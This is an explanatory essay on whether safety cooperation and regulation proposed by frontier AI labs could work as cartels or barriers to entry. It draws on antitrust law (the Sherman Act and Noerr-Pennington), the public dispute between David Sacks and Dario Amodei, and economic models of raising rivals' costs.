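# AI Safety Cooperation as a Pretext for Cartels and Barriers to Entry

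## What is the worry about AI safety cooperation?

AI safety cooperation is when companies that compete to build AI systems agree on precautions. They test each other's models, tell each other about accidents, write common standards or promise to hold back a model that turns out to be dangerous. Sometimes they ask the government for a law that would bind the whole industry. The worry is that the same acts can protect the companies from competition. Suppose the few firms able to release a stronger model next month all agree to wait. The public gets time to prepare for what the new models can do, but the firms also get extra months to sell their old models without fear that a competitor will overtake them. The text of the agreement could be the same whichever result the firms wanted.

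A cartel is an agreement among competitors to limit output, price, quality or innovation instead of competing on them. *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), a commentary from the Brookings think tank, calls for companies to work together on safety and raises the question of how to ensure that this work does not mask an anticompetitive alliance. In *AI & Antitrust*, Hua and Belfield find the same tension in European Union competition law.

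### Two routes

AI safety cooperation could harm competition in two ways, which people often confuse. On the private route, labs agree among themselves to limit what they build or release. Proposals for a common slowdown, such as the public call of September 2026, fall under this route as long as no law backs them. On the public route, labs ask government for rules that their competitors cannot meet, or can meet only at a cost that hurts them more than it hurts the labs (economists call this raising rivals' costs). Such rules also bind firms that never agreed to them, whereas a private agreement binds only the firms that join it.

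Existing private cooperation shows that it can be hard to tell safety measures from anticompetitive ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) describes the three companies sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit they founded with Microsoft in 2023. They want to detect "adversarial distillation", in which someone harvests a leading model's answers to build a competing one. This is a security measure, but also a joint effort by three competitors against Chinese rivals.

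### The frontier labs and their competitors

A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models. This argument centres on OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose main competitors abroad are DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Few companies can afford to develop such models. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI found that the cost of a final training run, the computation that produces the finished model, had grown by a factor of 2.4 each year since 2016. It projected runs costing more than $1 billion by 2027.

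The final training run is the smaller part of the cost of developing a model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Spending has since grown a great deal. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

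Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, explain why this cost structure favours a handful of firms. A developer pays for training once, however many people use the model, and answering one more question costs little. Average cost therefore falls as sales rise, and a newcomer with few customers must charge more or lose money. They conclude that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, where one firm can serve everybody more cheaply than several could. They expect intense competition behind the frontier. A Google engineer had argued in a leaked memo of May 2023 that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barrier against competitors. Vipra and Korinek reject that for the frontier itself, but Epoch AI's cost breakdown partly supports the engineer. If most of the money goes on finding out what works, a company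 that learns from the leaders can match them for a fraction of the price.

How concentrated the AI industry is depends on what one counts. Concentration is usually measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares, which reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of prices and competition in language-model services, reports that the index fell 54 percent in three years, from 4,558 at the start of 2023 to about 2,100. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent, and DeepSeek's rose from nothing to 13 percent within eighteen months. The top four firms still held 81 percent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply chains and industrial policy, calculates the index for the organisations that produce frontier models and gets about 490 for 2025, roughly what twenty developers of equal size would give. Market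 shares are more useful for judging which firms could raise prices, and the count of producers for judging who might compete with them if they did.

Many of those who might step in release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and then run or modify without the developer's permission. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models drew about 66 percent of activity on OpenRouter, a service through which software developers reach many companies' models, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. OpenRouter's users shop around more than most customers do, so the figure probably overstates the Chinese share of the whole market. China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, Epoch AI reports.

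Cheap, widely used models of this kind limit what the leading labs can charge. If the American labs privately agreed to hold back, some of their customers could move to a downloadable model that no signatory controls. A law against such models would remove that option and so help protect the private agreement. The law might also be a good one, since Vipra and Korinek see open models as a check on concentration that brings growing safety risks, because malicious people can get them too.

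### Why the labs say competition makes them cut corners

The labs' case for cooperating starts with the claim that racing keeps them from being as careful as they would like. OpenAI's charter warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". Jan Leike, who led the company's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, quotes both, along with a second departing OpenAI researcher who also blamed the other labs. That researcher said that everybody speeds up because even a developer that wants to be responsible knows that someone else can cut corners to catch up. These statements come from people with a stake or a grievance. They are good evidence of what insiders believe, but they don't measure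 how much less careful competition has made the labs.

AI labs face a collective-action problem. Every lab might prefer that all of them slow down, yet each gains by carrying on while the others slow. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) compares that failure with a conditional offer from Anthropic, which said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

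Sellers in a price-fixing cartel, like AI labs in a safety agreement, each promise to hold back if the others do. The sellers are all better off if everyone holds back, but each gains by undercutting the rest, so a cartel also solves a collective-action problem. If a cartel collapses, customers get lower prices, but if a safety agreement collapses and the labs are right about the danger, people who never bought anything from them may be harmed. Much therefore depends on whether the danger is real and whether the particular restraint reduces it, and neither is a question about competition.

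### Agreeing in private: Section 1 of the Sherman Act

In the United States, private agreements between companies are subject to Section 1 of the *Sherman Act*, passed in 1890, which makes it a felony to enter into a contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A company risks a fine of up to $100 million, and a person up to $1 million and ten years in prison. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) explains in its guide to the antitrust laws that prosecutors usually reserve criminal charges for clear and intentional violations. But anyone harmed by a violation can sue for three times the damage.

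Read literally, Section 1 would forbid two people to form a partnership, so the Supreme Court long ago confined it to unreasonable restraints. Judges use two tests to identify them. Under the per se rule, they condemn certain types of agreement, such as price fixing, bid rigging and market division, without hearing any justification. Under the rule of reason, they weigh the agreement's effect on competition. The Supreme Court's *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021), a case about limits on what colleges may give their athletes, sets out the usual steps. The plaintiff must first show a substantial anticompetitive effect. The defendant may then offer a procompetitive rationale, and the plaintiff may reply that less restrictive means would have achieved the same benefit. The choice of test often decides the outcome, because few plaintiffs get past the first step of the rule of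 reason. A group of professors told the Court that since 1977 judges had decided 809 of 897 rule-of-reason cases on the ground that the plaintiff had shown no substantial anticompetitive effect.

Labs that agree to pause are agreeing to stop developing and releasing products, and Felstead thinks a court could well treat this as a restriction of output and condemn it per se. A lab that pauses alone does not violate Section 1, which requires an agreement, but it achieves little. Firm commitments, notice to the others, verification and penalties for defectors would make a joint pause work, but they would also prove in court that an agreement existed. Labs could argue against per se treatment because the Court said in *Alston* that judges should reserve it for kinds of restraint with which they have considerable experience, and they have little experience with pauses that begin when a model fails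 a safety test.

Even under the rule of reason, courts may not accept safety as a justification for restricting competition. In 1978 an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous work. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", and in *Alston* it repeated that an industry that thinks itself too special for competition should take its case to Congress. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) suggests that judges might be kinder to AI labs because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on outsiders, but a lab's lawyers would still have to advise it to rely on that. Felstead also warns that the prospect of antitrust scrutiny may deter even plainly beneficial cooperation.

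### Asking government: the Noerr-Pennington doctrine

The Noerr-Pennington doctrine strongly protects companies that take their case to Congress. Genuinely petitioning the government does not violate antitrust law, even when the petitioner aims to hurt competitors. Noerr, the first of the two cases that gave the doctrine its name, was partly about safety.

By the middle of the twentieth century, American railroads were losing long-distance freight to trucks. A group of them hired a public relations firm to campaign for tighter weight limits, higher taxes on heavy trucks and stricter enforcement, arguing that trucks damaged roads and endangered drivers. The firm presented much of its material as the views of independent citizens' groups. The truckers sued, and the trial judge found that the railroads' only purpose was to destroy them as competitors. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference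 v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that finding but ruled for the railroads. The Court reasoned that legislators need to hear from the people they represent, and that those who hope to profit from a law often supply much of the information about it. It considered the use of fake citizens' groups reprehensible but irrelevant under the Sherman Act. The Court left one exception for "sham" campaigns, which only pretend to seek government action and are really meant to interfere directly with a competitor's business.

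Both routes appear in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United Mine Workers of America v. Pennington* (1965). A small coal company alleged that the miners' union and the large mine operators had agreed to drive small mines out of business by making every mine pay a wage that the small ones could not afford. It also alleged that the union and the operators had jointly persuaded the Secretary of Labor to set a high minimum wage for companies selling coal to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer. The Court held that the private agreement, if the company could prove it, was not exempt from antitrust law. The lobbying was lawful, even as part of a larger illegal scheme, and the company could not recover damages for losses caused by the Secretary's decision. Justice Douglas wrote in a concurring opinion that Congress "can design an oligopoly for our society, if it chooses," but that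 business alone cannot.

Three AI labs that sign a promise to release nothing above a certain level of capability risk years of litigation and triple damages. The Sherman Act would not stop the same labs from asking Congress for a licence requirement that only they can satisfy, even if they wanted it in order to shut out competitors. If Congress agreed, obeying the new law would not be a conspiracy either. Antitrust enforcers can police agreements between labs, but nearly all of the checking of laws that labs lobby for falls to legislators and whoever informs them.

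### Motive and effect

A firm's reasons for wanting a rule are separate from the rule's effects. In the railroads' case, the trial judge thought their motive was wholly hostile, but he did not find any particular part of their publicity to be false. He complained that they exaggerated a "dramatic fragment of truth". Where heavy trucks were breaking up the roads, a weight limit would have protected those roads whatever the railroads hoped to gain.

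A safety rule can hurt small competitors even when the lab proposing it is sincere. Suppose a lab that fears its own technology asks for a testing requirement that costs every developer $10 million a year. That sum would hardly matter to a company that spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a single quarter, but it might force a start-up with twenty employees to close.

Proving that a law had entrenched the leading labs also would not show whether it had made anyone safer. Vipra and Korinek point out that a concentrated market may reduce the pressure to release early and give producers more reason to consider their systems' risks. They also point out that when much of the economy depends on one or a few models, the whole economy shares those models' flaws.

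Courts mostly disregard motive, whether competitors act through private agreements or through lobbying. The engineers' private ban was unlawful despite their concern for public safety, while the railroads were allowed to lobby even though they wanted to ruin the truckers. However, the Court said in *Pennington* that a trial judge might still admit evidence of lawful lobbying to show the purpose and character of a private agreement. What a lab asks of government could therefore one day help a court decide the purpose of its agreements with other labs.

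## Who says that safety rules serve the leading labs, and what do the labs answer?

The claim that frontier labs support safety regulation because it keeps competitors out, known as the regulatory-moat hypothesis, became common in 2023. That May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the developers of the most capable models, but that he did not want to slow down small start-ups. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote the next month that some AI executives wanted a government-protected cartel. In September Bill Gurley, another venture capitalist, gave a talk on industries where established firms had used regulation to shut out newcomers, and warned that the same could happen in AI. In October Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research group, said that large companies were spreading fear of human extinction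 because they would rather not compete with open-weight models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry's interests over the public's.

These critics feared a licensing requirement that rich labs could meet but small or open-weight developers could not. Anyone can test that fear against the text of a proposed law, but it is much harder to find out why Altman called for licensing.

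### Sacks's accusation against Anthropic

David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, revived the charge in October 2025 in response to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) quotes Sacks as accusing Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Sacks also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem". Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

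One can check whether Anthropic is behind the state bills by looking up who drafted them and who lobbied for them. R Street, a free-market think tank, counts more than 1,500 AI-related bills in state legislatures within a year, so Sacks would need to connect Anthropic to many of them, or at least to the few that matter most. One could measure the damage to start-ups by what they spend on compliance and how many give up. The charge of "fear-mongering" is harder to prove, because it implies that Anthropic knowingly exaggerates the danger.

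Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, argues in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) that safety rules would protect the leading labs from competition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had proposed that the federal government be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that only companies as rich as Anthropic could afford the tests, and that a start-up with ten employees could not cope with complex compliance rules. Both are factual claims that depend on whom the rules would cover and what compliance would cost. Miller also complains that limits on exporting advanced chips to China pushed the country into building a stronger chip industry of its own. This complaint fits the charge badly, because a firm seeking protection from Chinese competitors would not want that result.

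### Amodei's reply

On the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, the investor Gavin Baker repeated a second-hand story that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic gave its fullest answer on 15 August 2026, when it called the story "complete and utter nonsense", according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* (Kahn, 2026). Sacks later pointed out that Amodei himself had not directly addressed it.

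In a post on X, Amodei rejected the idea that we must choose between concentrating AI in a few hands through regulation and distributing it widely. He wrote that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that fair institutions can spread power out. He compared them to the courts, which can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

Amodei then answered the moat charge by writing that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. Two California bills, SB 53 and SB 1047, exempted companies below a certain revenue or training cost. The testing that Anthropic has urged on the White House and the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would be stricter for frontier models than for less advanced ones. Amodei also mentioned pacing, which means deliberately slowing improvements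 in the capabilities of frontier models. Anthropic's preferred version would hold back only the very best models while others caught up, which he said would hurt the frontier labs' business.

He also argued that AI tends to concentrate power whatever the law does, because of scaling laws: models improve predictably as developers put more resources into them. Open-weight models help somewhat, but people need chips to run them, so some of the power passes to whoever owns the most chips. Those are roughly the same frontier labs, plus perhaps the hardware companies. Amodei thought that the right rules could reduce AI's dangers and constrain the labs while leaving room for open-weight models. In the same exchange, he conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised (Ma, 2026, *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of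 trust*).

His claim about exemptions is the easiest to check, because the bills state their thresholds. But exempting small firms does not show that the rules spare the competitors the labs worry about most. A well-funded developer a few months behind the frontier, especially one that gives its models away, threatens Anthropic's prices, while a start-up with ten employees does not. Amodei supports the Trump administration's reported plan to test open-weight models when they get closer to the frontier, which is also when they become serious competition. The test might be entirely justified, since more capable models can do more harm.

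Sacks replied that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences in the US. He wrote that models would have to queue for approval and that the United States would fall behind China, which would not adopt the same constraints. Sacks says that Amodei opposes distributing frontier AI because it is so powerful, and that he himself opposes centralising it for the same reason.

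Amodei had also backed an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an AI version of FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal oversight. Sacks attacked the idea on his podcast on 21 August. According to Shortform's summary of the episode, *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026), he said such a body would be a government agency in practice and that FINRA protects big banks from start-ups. He also predicted that regulators would end up banning open-weight models by applying standards those models, by design, cannot meet.

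Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, answers Sacks by pointing to San Francisco's restaurants. The city's food-safety and labour rules are probably easier for large chains to follow, yet it has more than 3,000 restaurants. He also points out that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labelling AI-generated content. The restaurant example shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, but it is weak evidence about frontier AI, where entry costs are far higher and the loss of even one or two firms would make a large difference.

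### Capture without bad faith

R Street's version of the charge does not require anyone to lie. It uses the economist Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", named for the Baptists who supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and the bootleggers who benefited because the bans closed their legal competitors. In R Street's account, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading AI firms are the bootleggers. The advocates, many of them sincere, persuade legislators that AI is dangerous. The firms, which may share the advocates' beliefs, then use their expertise and political connections to shape the details so that the costs fall hardest on smaller companies. People who might have founded the next AI company have little say because they have not yet entered the market. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also observes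 that regulated firms often shape rules to suit their business and that this need not involve corruption.

If R Street is right, it doesn't matter whether Amodei is sincere. R Street's explanation of why the firms would want protection, that they face strong competition, can be checked. It reports that the technological lead has alternated among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 percent since 2023. Firms under such pressure have much to gain from a legal barrier. If Amodei is right that scale concentrates AI anyway, they have less need of one, though a firm with a natural advantage might still want a legal one. Market concentration has fallen since 2023, as R Street's account would suggest, but the top four firms' 81 percent share fits Amodei's view.

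Thomas Metcalf's paper *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), in the journal *AI & Society*, explains why AI regulation is especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) cites Metcalf for three causes: rapid innovation, unequal information and concentrated resources. Officials' knowledge of AI models soon goes out of date, so they must ask the companies how new ones work. Outsiders cannot easily check what the companies know about their own systems, and the companies have the money to take part in every consultation. *Law Proofing the Future* adds that technology companies calling for regulation often help to write it, and so turn "public fears into private moats". These arguments give reasons to expect capture but do not show that it has happened. The same three conditions would also help labs to obtain rules that are too weak.

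Other writers have proposed remedies for capture. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* recommends more technical expertise in government and civil society, funding that does not depend on the industry, and stricter transparency and ethics requirements. Clark wrote *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) with the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield before he helped to found Anthropic. It proposes that governments set the goals while private regulators compete to sell oversight to AI companies, but acknowledges that these regulators might collude with each other or help their customers cheat.

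R Street would rely more on private bodies, such as insurers and voluntary standard-setters, and expects customers to abandon any whose assurances prove worthless. It offers credit-rating agencies as a model, but before the 2008 financial crisis those agencies gave top ratings to bad mortgage securities while the sellers paid their fees. If competing labs write the standards themselves, this approach also replaces the risk of regulatory capture with the risk of a cartel.

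### Critics who want stronger regulation

Critics on the left also distrust the labs but want more laws. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) calls Trump a fool for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to a September 2026 essay in which Amodei argued for slowing AI development. Karpf believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, since he is "not worried enough to delay going public". In Karpf's view, Amodei wants government to require every lab to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little and its competitors more. One could check this by comparing each lab's current practices with the rule's requirements.

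Much of Karpf's criticism concerns a plan to give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, employee-like access to each frontier lab. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires it and enforces the requirement with heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so evaluators earning a fifth of that would eventually apply to work there. If they earned as much as the lab's own staff, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf expects something like the relationship between Enron and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

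Karpf's prediction about jobs could be tested by counting how many evaluators go to work for labs they have evaluated. The Enron comparison fits a voluntary scheme better than a legally enforced one, and Karpf himself lists mandatory evaluation among Amodei's proposals. He also writes that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself, but in August Amodei had endorsed the administration's reported plan to test frontier models before release. Karpf would rather have the government use its existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who says the commission could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

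Other critics of industry influence worry that the labs will get too little regulation. The 17 policy experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* mainly feared that capture would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that overemphasised certain goals. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and ten named the capture of academic research. *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, by the Dublin research group AIAL, looked for 27 patterns of corporate influence in 100 articles published around the negotiation of the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases. The count shows that accounts of such influence are common, but it does not measure how far the influence changed any law.

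A lab can be accused of regulatory capture whether it lobbies for a strict rule or a lax one. To test the accusation, a critic has to say beforehand which rule a lab that cared only about profit would want.

### Inferring a motive from an interest

Some versions of the charge rest almost entirely on what the labs stand to gain. Doescher (2026) argues in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* that unless Anthropic's revenue keeps accelerating, the company needs AI to remain an "effective oligopoly". Kahn relays a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's revenue had reached a rate of $65 billion a year by August 2026, more than seven times the rate at the end of 2025. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. A firm in that position has an interest in weaker competition whether or not Amodei believes his own warnings.

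If a financial interest were enough to discredit an argument, it would discredit the arguments of most people in this dispute, including the accusers. Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out. Andreessen's venture capital firm, which invests in AI start-ups, hosted Sacks in November 2025 for a discussion that a16z's *David Sacks* (2025) advertised as exposing the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. In 2023, LeCun's employer was giving away the weights of its own models.

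Interests are more useful for making predictions. A lab that wanted to burden start-ups would favour low thresholds and oppose exemptions. Amodei says that Anthropic objected to SB 1047's threshold because it was lower than the $500 million in SB 53. If the record confirms this, the objection is evidence against the claim that Anthropic wanted to burden start-ups. Anthropic could still want to hold back well-funded competitors near the frontier, since they would exceed either threshold.

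## How can a costly rule make the firm that pays it richer?

A firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its competitors' costs more. The competitors produce less or close, the market price rises, and the firm may gain more from the higher price than it pays to comply. The standard account is Steven Salop and David Scheffman's *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), which lists several ways to raise competitors' costs, including advertising wars, deals that cut rivals off from suppliers, and lobbying for regulation.

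Amodei answers the charge that regulation would give Anthropic a moat by saying that the company tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies down. Such rules would also impose costs on Anthropic, but we can only tell whether it is making a sacrifice by comparing its costs with those of other firms.

### One large firm and many small ones

Salop and Scheffman start with a market that has one dominant firm and a "fringe" of small ones. Each fringe firm is too small to move the price, so it takes the price as given and produces until one more unit would cost more to make than it sells for. The dominant firm serves the remaining customers and chooses the price and output that maximize its profit.

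Suppose a new rule raises the small firms' cost of producing each unit. Some of their output is no longer profitable at the old price, so they sell less, and the dominant firm can sell as much as before at a higher price. The rule makes the dominant firm richer if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. For example, suppose the small firms withdraw 10 units, and each $1 increase in price reduces the shortfall by 2 units, because some customers stop buying and the small firms resume some production. The price must rise by $5 to eliminate the shortfall. If complying costs the dominant firm $1 a unit, it earns $4 more on each unit it sells.

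How much of the small firms' extra cost reaches the price depends mainly on the customers. With the dominant firm's output held fixed, the relation is:

price rise = R ÷ (1 + e ÷ (s × f))

Here R is the increase in the small firms' cost of producing one more unit, and s is their combined market share. The elasticity of demand, e, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and f is the percentage by which the small firms increase their output in response to the same rise. Suppose the small firms have 40 percent of the market and f is 2. If e is 0.5, a rule that costs them $1 a unit raises the price by about 62 cents. If customers respond more strongly to price, with an e of 2, the price rises by only 29 cents. A dominant firm whose own costs rose by 40 cents a unit would gain in the first market and lose in the second.

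Salop and Scheffman compare this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to ruin its competitors and hopes to recover the money later. A large predator sells more than its victim, so it loses money faster. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit at once, even if no rival closes, and it needs no reserves to pay for a price war. They observe that a mandatory product standard may cost its sponsor almost nothing.

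Their longer paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), treats regulation as something the dominant firm can adjust, and its results are less clear-cut. The small firms sometimes earn higher profits because they also sell at the higher price. Salop and Scheffman write that the conduct then looks more like collusion than predation. So a lack of complaints from small firms does not prove that a rule is harmless to customers. In unusual cases, the price can fall.

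### Two firms and a cost on every unit

A few large companies lead frontier AI, so a model of two big firms responding to each other fits it better. In the Cournot model, each firm chooses how much to produce based on what it expects the other to produce. The price then settles at the level where customers will buy everything the two firms produce.

Call one firm the leader and the other the rival. Let the price be 100 minus their total output, and let c₁ and c₂ be what a unit costs the leader and the rival to make. If the leader produces q₁ and the rival q₂, the leader earns

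(100 − q₁ − q₂ − c₁) × q₁

and does best by producing (100 − c₁ − q₂) ÷ 2. The rival reasons in the same way. Solving the two equations together gives the leader's output:

q₁ = (100 − 2c₁ + c₂) ÷ 3

The leader's margin on each unit, the price minus c₁, equals the quantity it sells, q₁, so its profit is q₁ squared. When each firm's unit cost is 20, each sells 26.67 units at a price of 46.67 and earns about 711.

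Now a rule adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and 12 to the rival's. The price rises by 5, which covers the leader's added cost and leaves it 2 more in margin per unit. The leader also sells slightly more, and its profit rises to about 822, while the rival's falls to about 387.

The formula for q₁ subtracts twice the leader's own cost and adds the rival's cost once, so in general the leader gains only if the rival's cost rises by more than twice as much as its own. The price leads to the same condition. It rises by a third of the two increases combined, which is more than the leader's increase only when the rival's is more than double. The table shows what other rules would do in the same market.

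| Added to leader's unit cost | Added to rival's unit cost | Price | Leader's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 46.67 | 711 | 711 |
| 3 | 12 | 51.67 | 822 | 387 |
| 3 | 3 | 48.67 | 659 | 659 |
| 3 | 0 | 47.67 | 608 | 765 |
| 7 | 12 | 53.00 | 676 | 441 |

The condition is easier to meet when more rivals are affected. With two rivals, each one's increase must be more than one and a half times the leader's, but with nine it need only be about 11 percent larger.

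The same rule can cost one firm four times as much per unit as another if their production methods differ. In the *Pennington* coal case, a uniform wage would have hurt the small mines more because they relied more on labour and less on machines than the large operators did. Likewise, an AI lab that has already automated its safety monitoring might be able to monitor every query cheaply, while a competitor has to hire people to do it.

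When the rule adds 3 to the leader's unit cost and 12 to the rival's, the rival loses about 324 and customers lose about 254 through the higher price. The leader gains only 111, so the combined loss to all three groups is about 468. The rule is still a good one if it prevents harm worth more than that.

### A flat cost that drives a competitor out

Many regulatory costs do not depend on how much a firm sells. A safety audit of an AI model costs about the same whether a thousand people use the model or a billion. Krattenmaker and Salop (1986), in *Anticompetitive Exclusion*, point out that a flat cost does not raise prices directly, because established firms base their prices on the cost of supplying one more unit. A flat cost helps the leading firm only if a competitor closes or gives up plans to expand.

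Suppose the leader still makes each unit for 20 but the rival needs 50. The leader earns about 1,344 and the rival only about 44. A flat charge of 50 on each firm would leave the rival with a loss, so it closes. The leader then has the market to itself, sells 40 units at 60 and earns 1,550 after paying the charge, about 206 more than before. Although the new price is above the rival's unit cost, the rival would lose money by returning. While the leader sells 40 units, the rival could earn at most 25 before the charge, which is half of what it would have to pay.

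A charge above about 44 would wipe out the rival's profit, and the leader would come out ahead as long as the charge stayed below about 256, the amount it gains from monopoly. The leader could benefit even if it paid more than the rival. For example, if the rule cost the leader 200 and the rival 50, the leader would still make 1,400.

Hviid and Olczak (2015), in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, show that this works in a wide range of markets, even when the firm seeking the rule is no more efficient than its competitors. For example, three equal firms might each have unit costs of 20 and pay 260 a year to stay in business. Each earns 400 before that yearly cost and 140 after it. No fourth firm enters, because with four firms each would earn only 256 before the yearly cost, which is too little to cover it. If a rule then raises the yearly cost to just over 400, one of the three firms has to leave.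 The remaining two each earn about 711 before the yearly cost and 311 after it, more than double their earlier profit, even though the yearly cost has risen by over 50 percent.

Any of the three firms might be the one that leaves, so a firm should want such a rule only if it is confident of surviving. Hviid and Olczak argue that asking for the rule can itself help convince competitors that the firm expects to outlast them. A firm that expected to leave, or to go on sharing the market, would have no reason to want higher costs. In the example with unit costs of 20 and 50, a charge of 30 might be enough to make the rival leave. The rival may take the leader's request as a sign that the leader will produce the full 40 units, in which case it can expect staying to earn it only 25 before paying the charge.

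A flat charge that drives out a high-cost producer does not necessarily waste resources overall. In the same example, customers lose about 139 and the rival loses 44, but the leader gains slightly more than they lose together, because production moves to the firm that makes each unit for 20. *Protection Without Discrimination* (Rebeyrol, 2023) describes the same mechanism in international trade, where rules that raise every firm's costs equally make some firms leave and shift sales to the most efficient. But the example covers only one period, so it leaves out what customers lose if a rival closes before its costs fall. In AI, followers copy leaders quickly, so a rival with high costs this year might have had low costs the next.

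Hviid and Olczak warn regulators not to assume that a firm is public-spirited when it supports a rule that seems to hurt it, because the firm may expect the rule to remove competitors. They add that firms which have already spent money they cannot recover may stay in the market at a loss. Those firms then have a reason to compete less fiercely, so a flat cost can encourage collusion even if no firm leaves.

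### Why industries ask for regulation

George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) argues that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry" and mainly serves its interests. Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* notes that Stigler's article, now identified with the idea of "regulatory capture", never uses the phrase.

Stigler asks why an industry with political power would want rules when it could ask for money. American limits on imported oil cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, but he thinks the industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash. He argues that refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery that opened, while a barrier to newcomers keeps the benefit among existing firms. Stigler therefore expects every industry with enough political power to try to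 control entry.

He tested the theory on the limits that American states set on truck weights in the early 1930s, when railroads were beginning to lose freight to trucks. States allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more trucks and where the average rail journey was longer, because trucks threatened railroads less on long journeys. They also allowed heavier trucks where more of the roads had good surfaces, as one would expect if legislators cared about road damage. These three factors explained about half of the variation between states. Some rules are hard to explain by road damage. Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the trains.

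In his other test, Stigler expected states to license large, city-based occupations first, but more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A ProMarket essay for the article's fiftieth anniversary lists five core weaknesses, starting with overclaiming. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends a less absolute version of Stigler's theory, accepting that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. For example, large drug companies can afford to prove that a medicine is safe and effective far more easily than small ones can.

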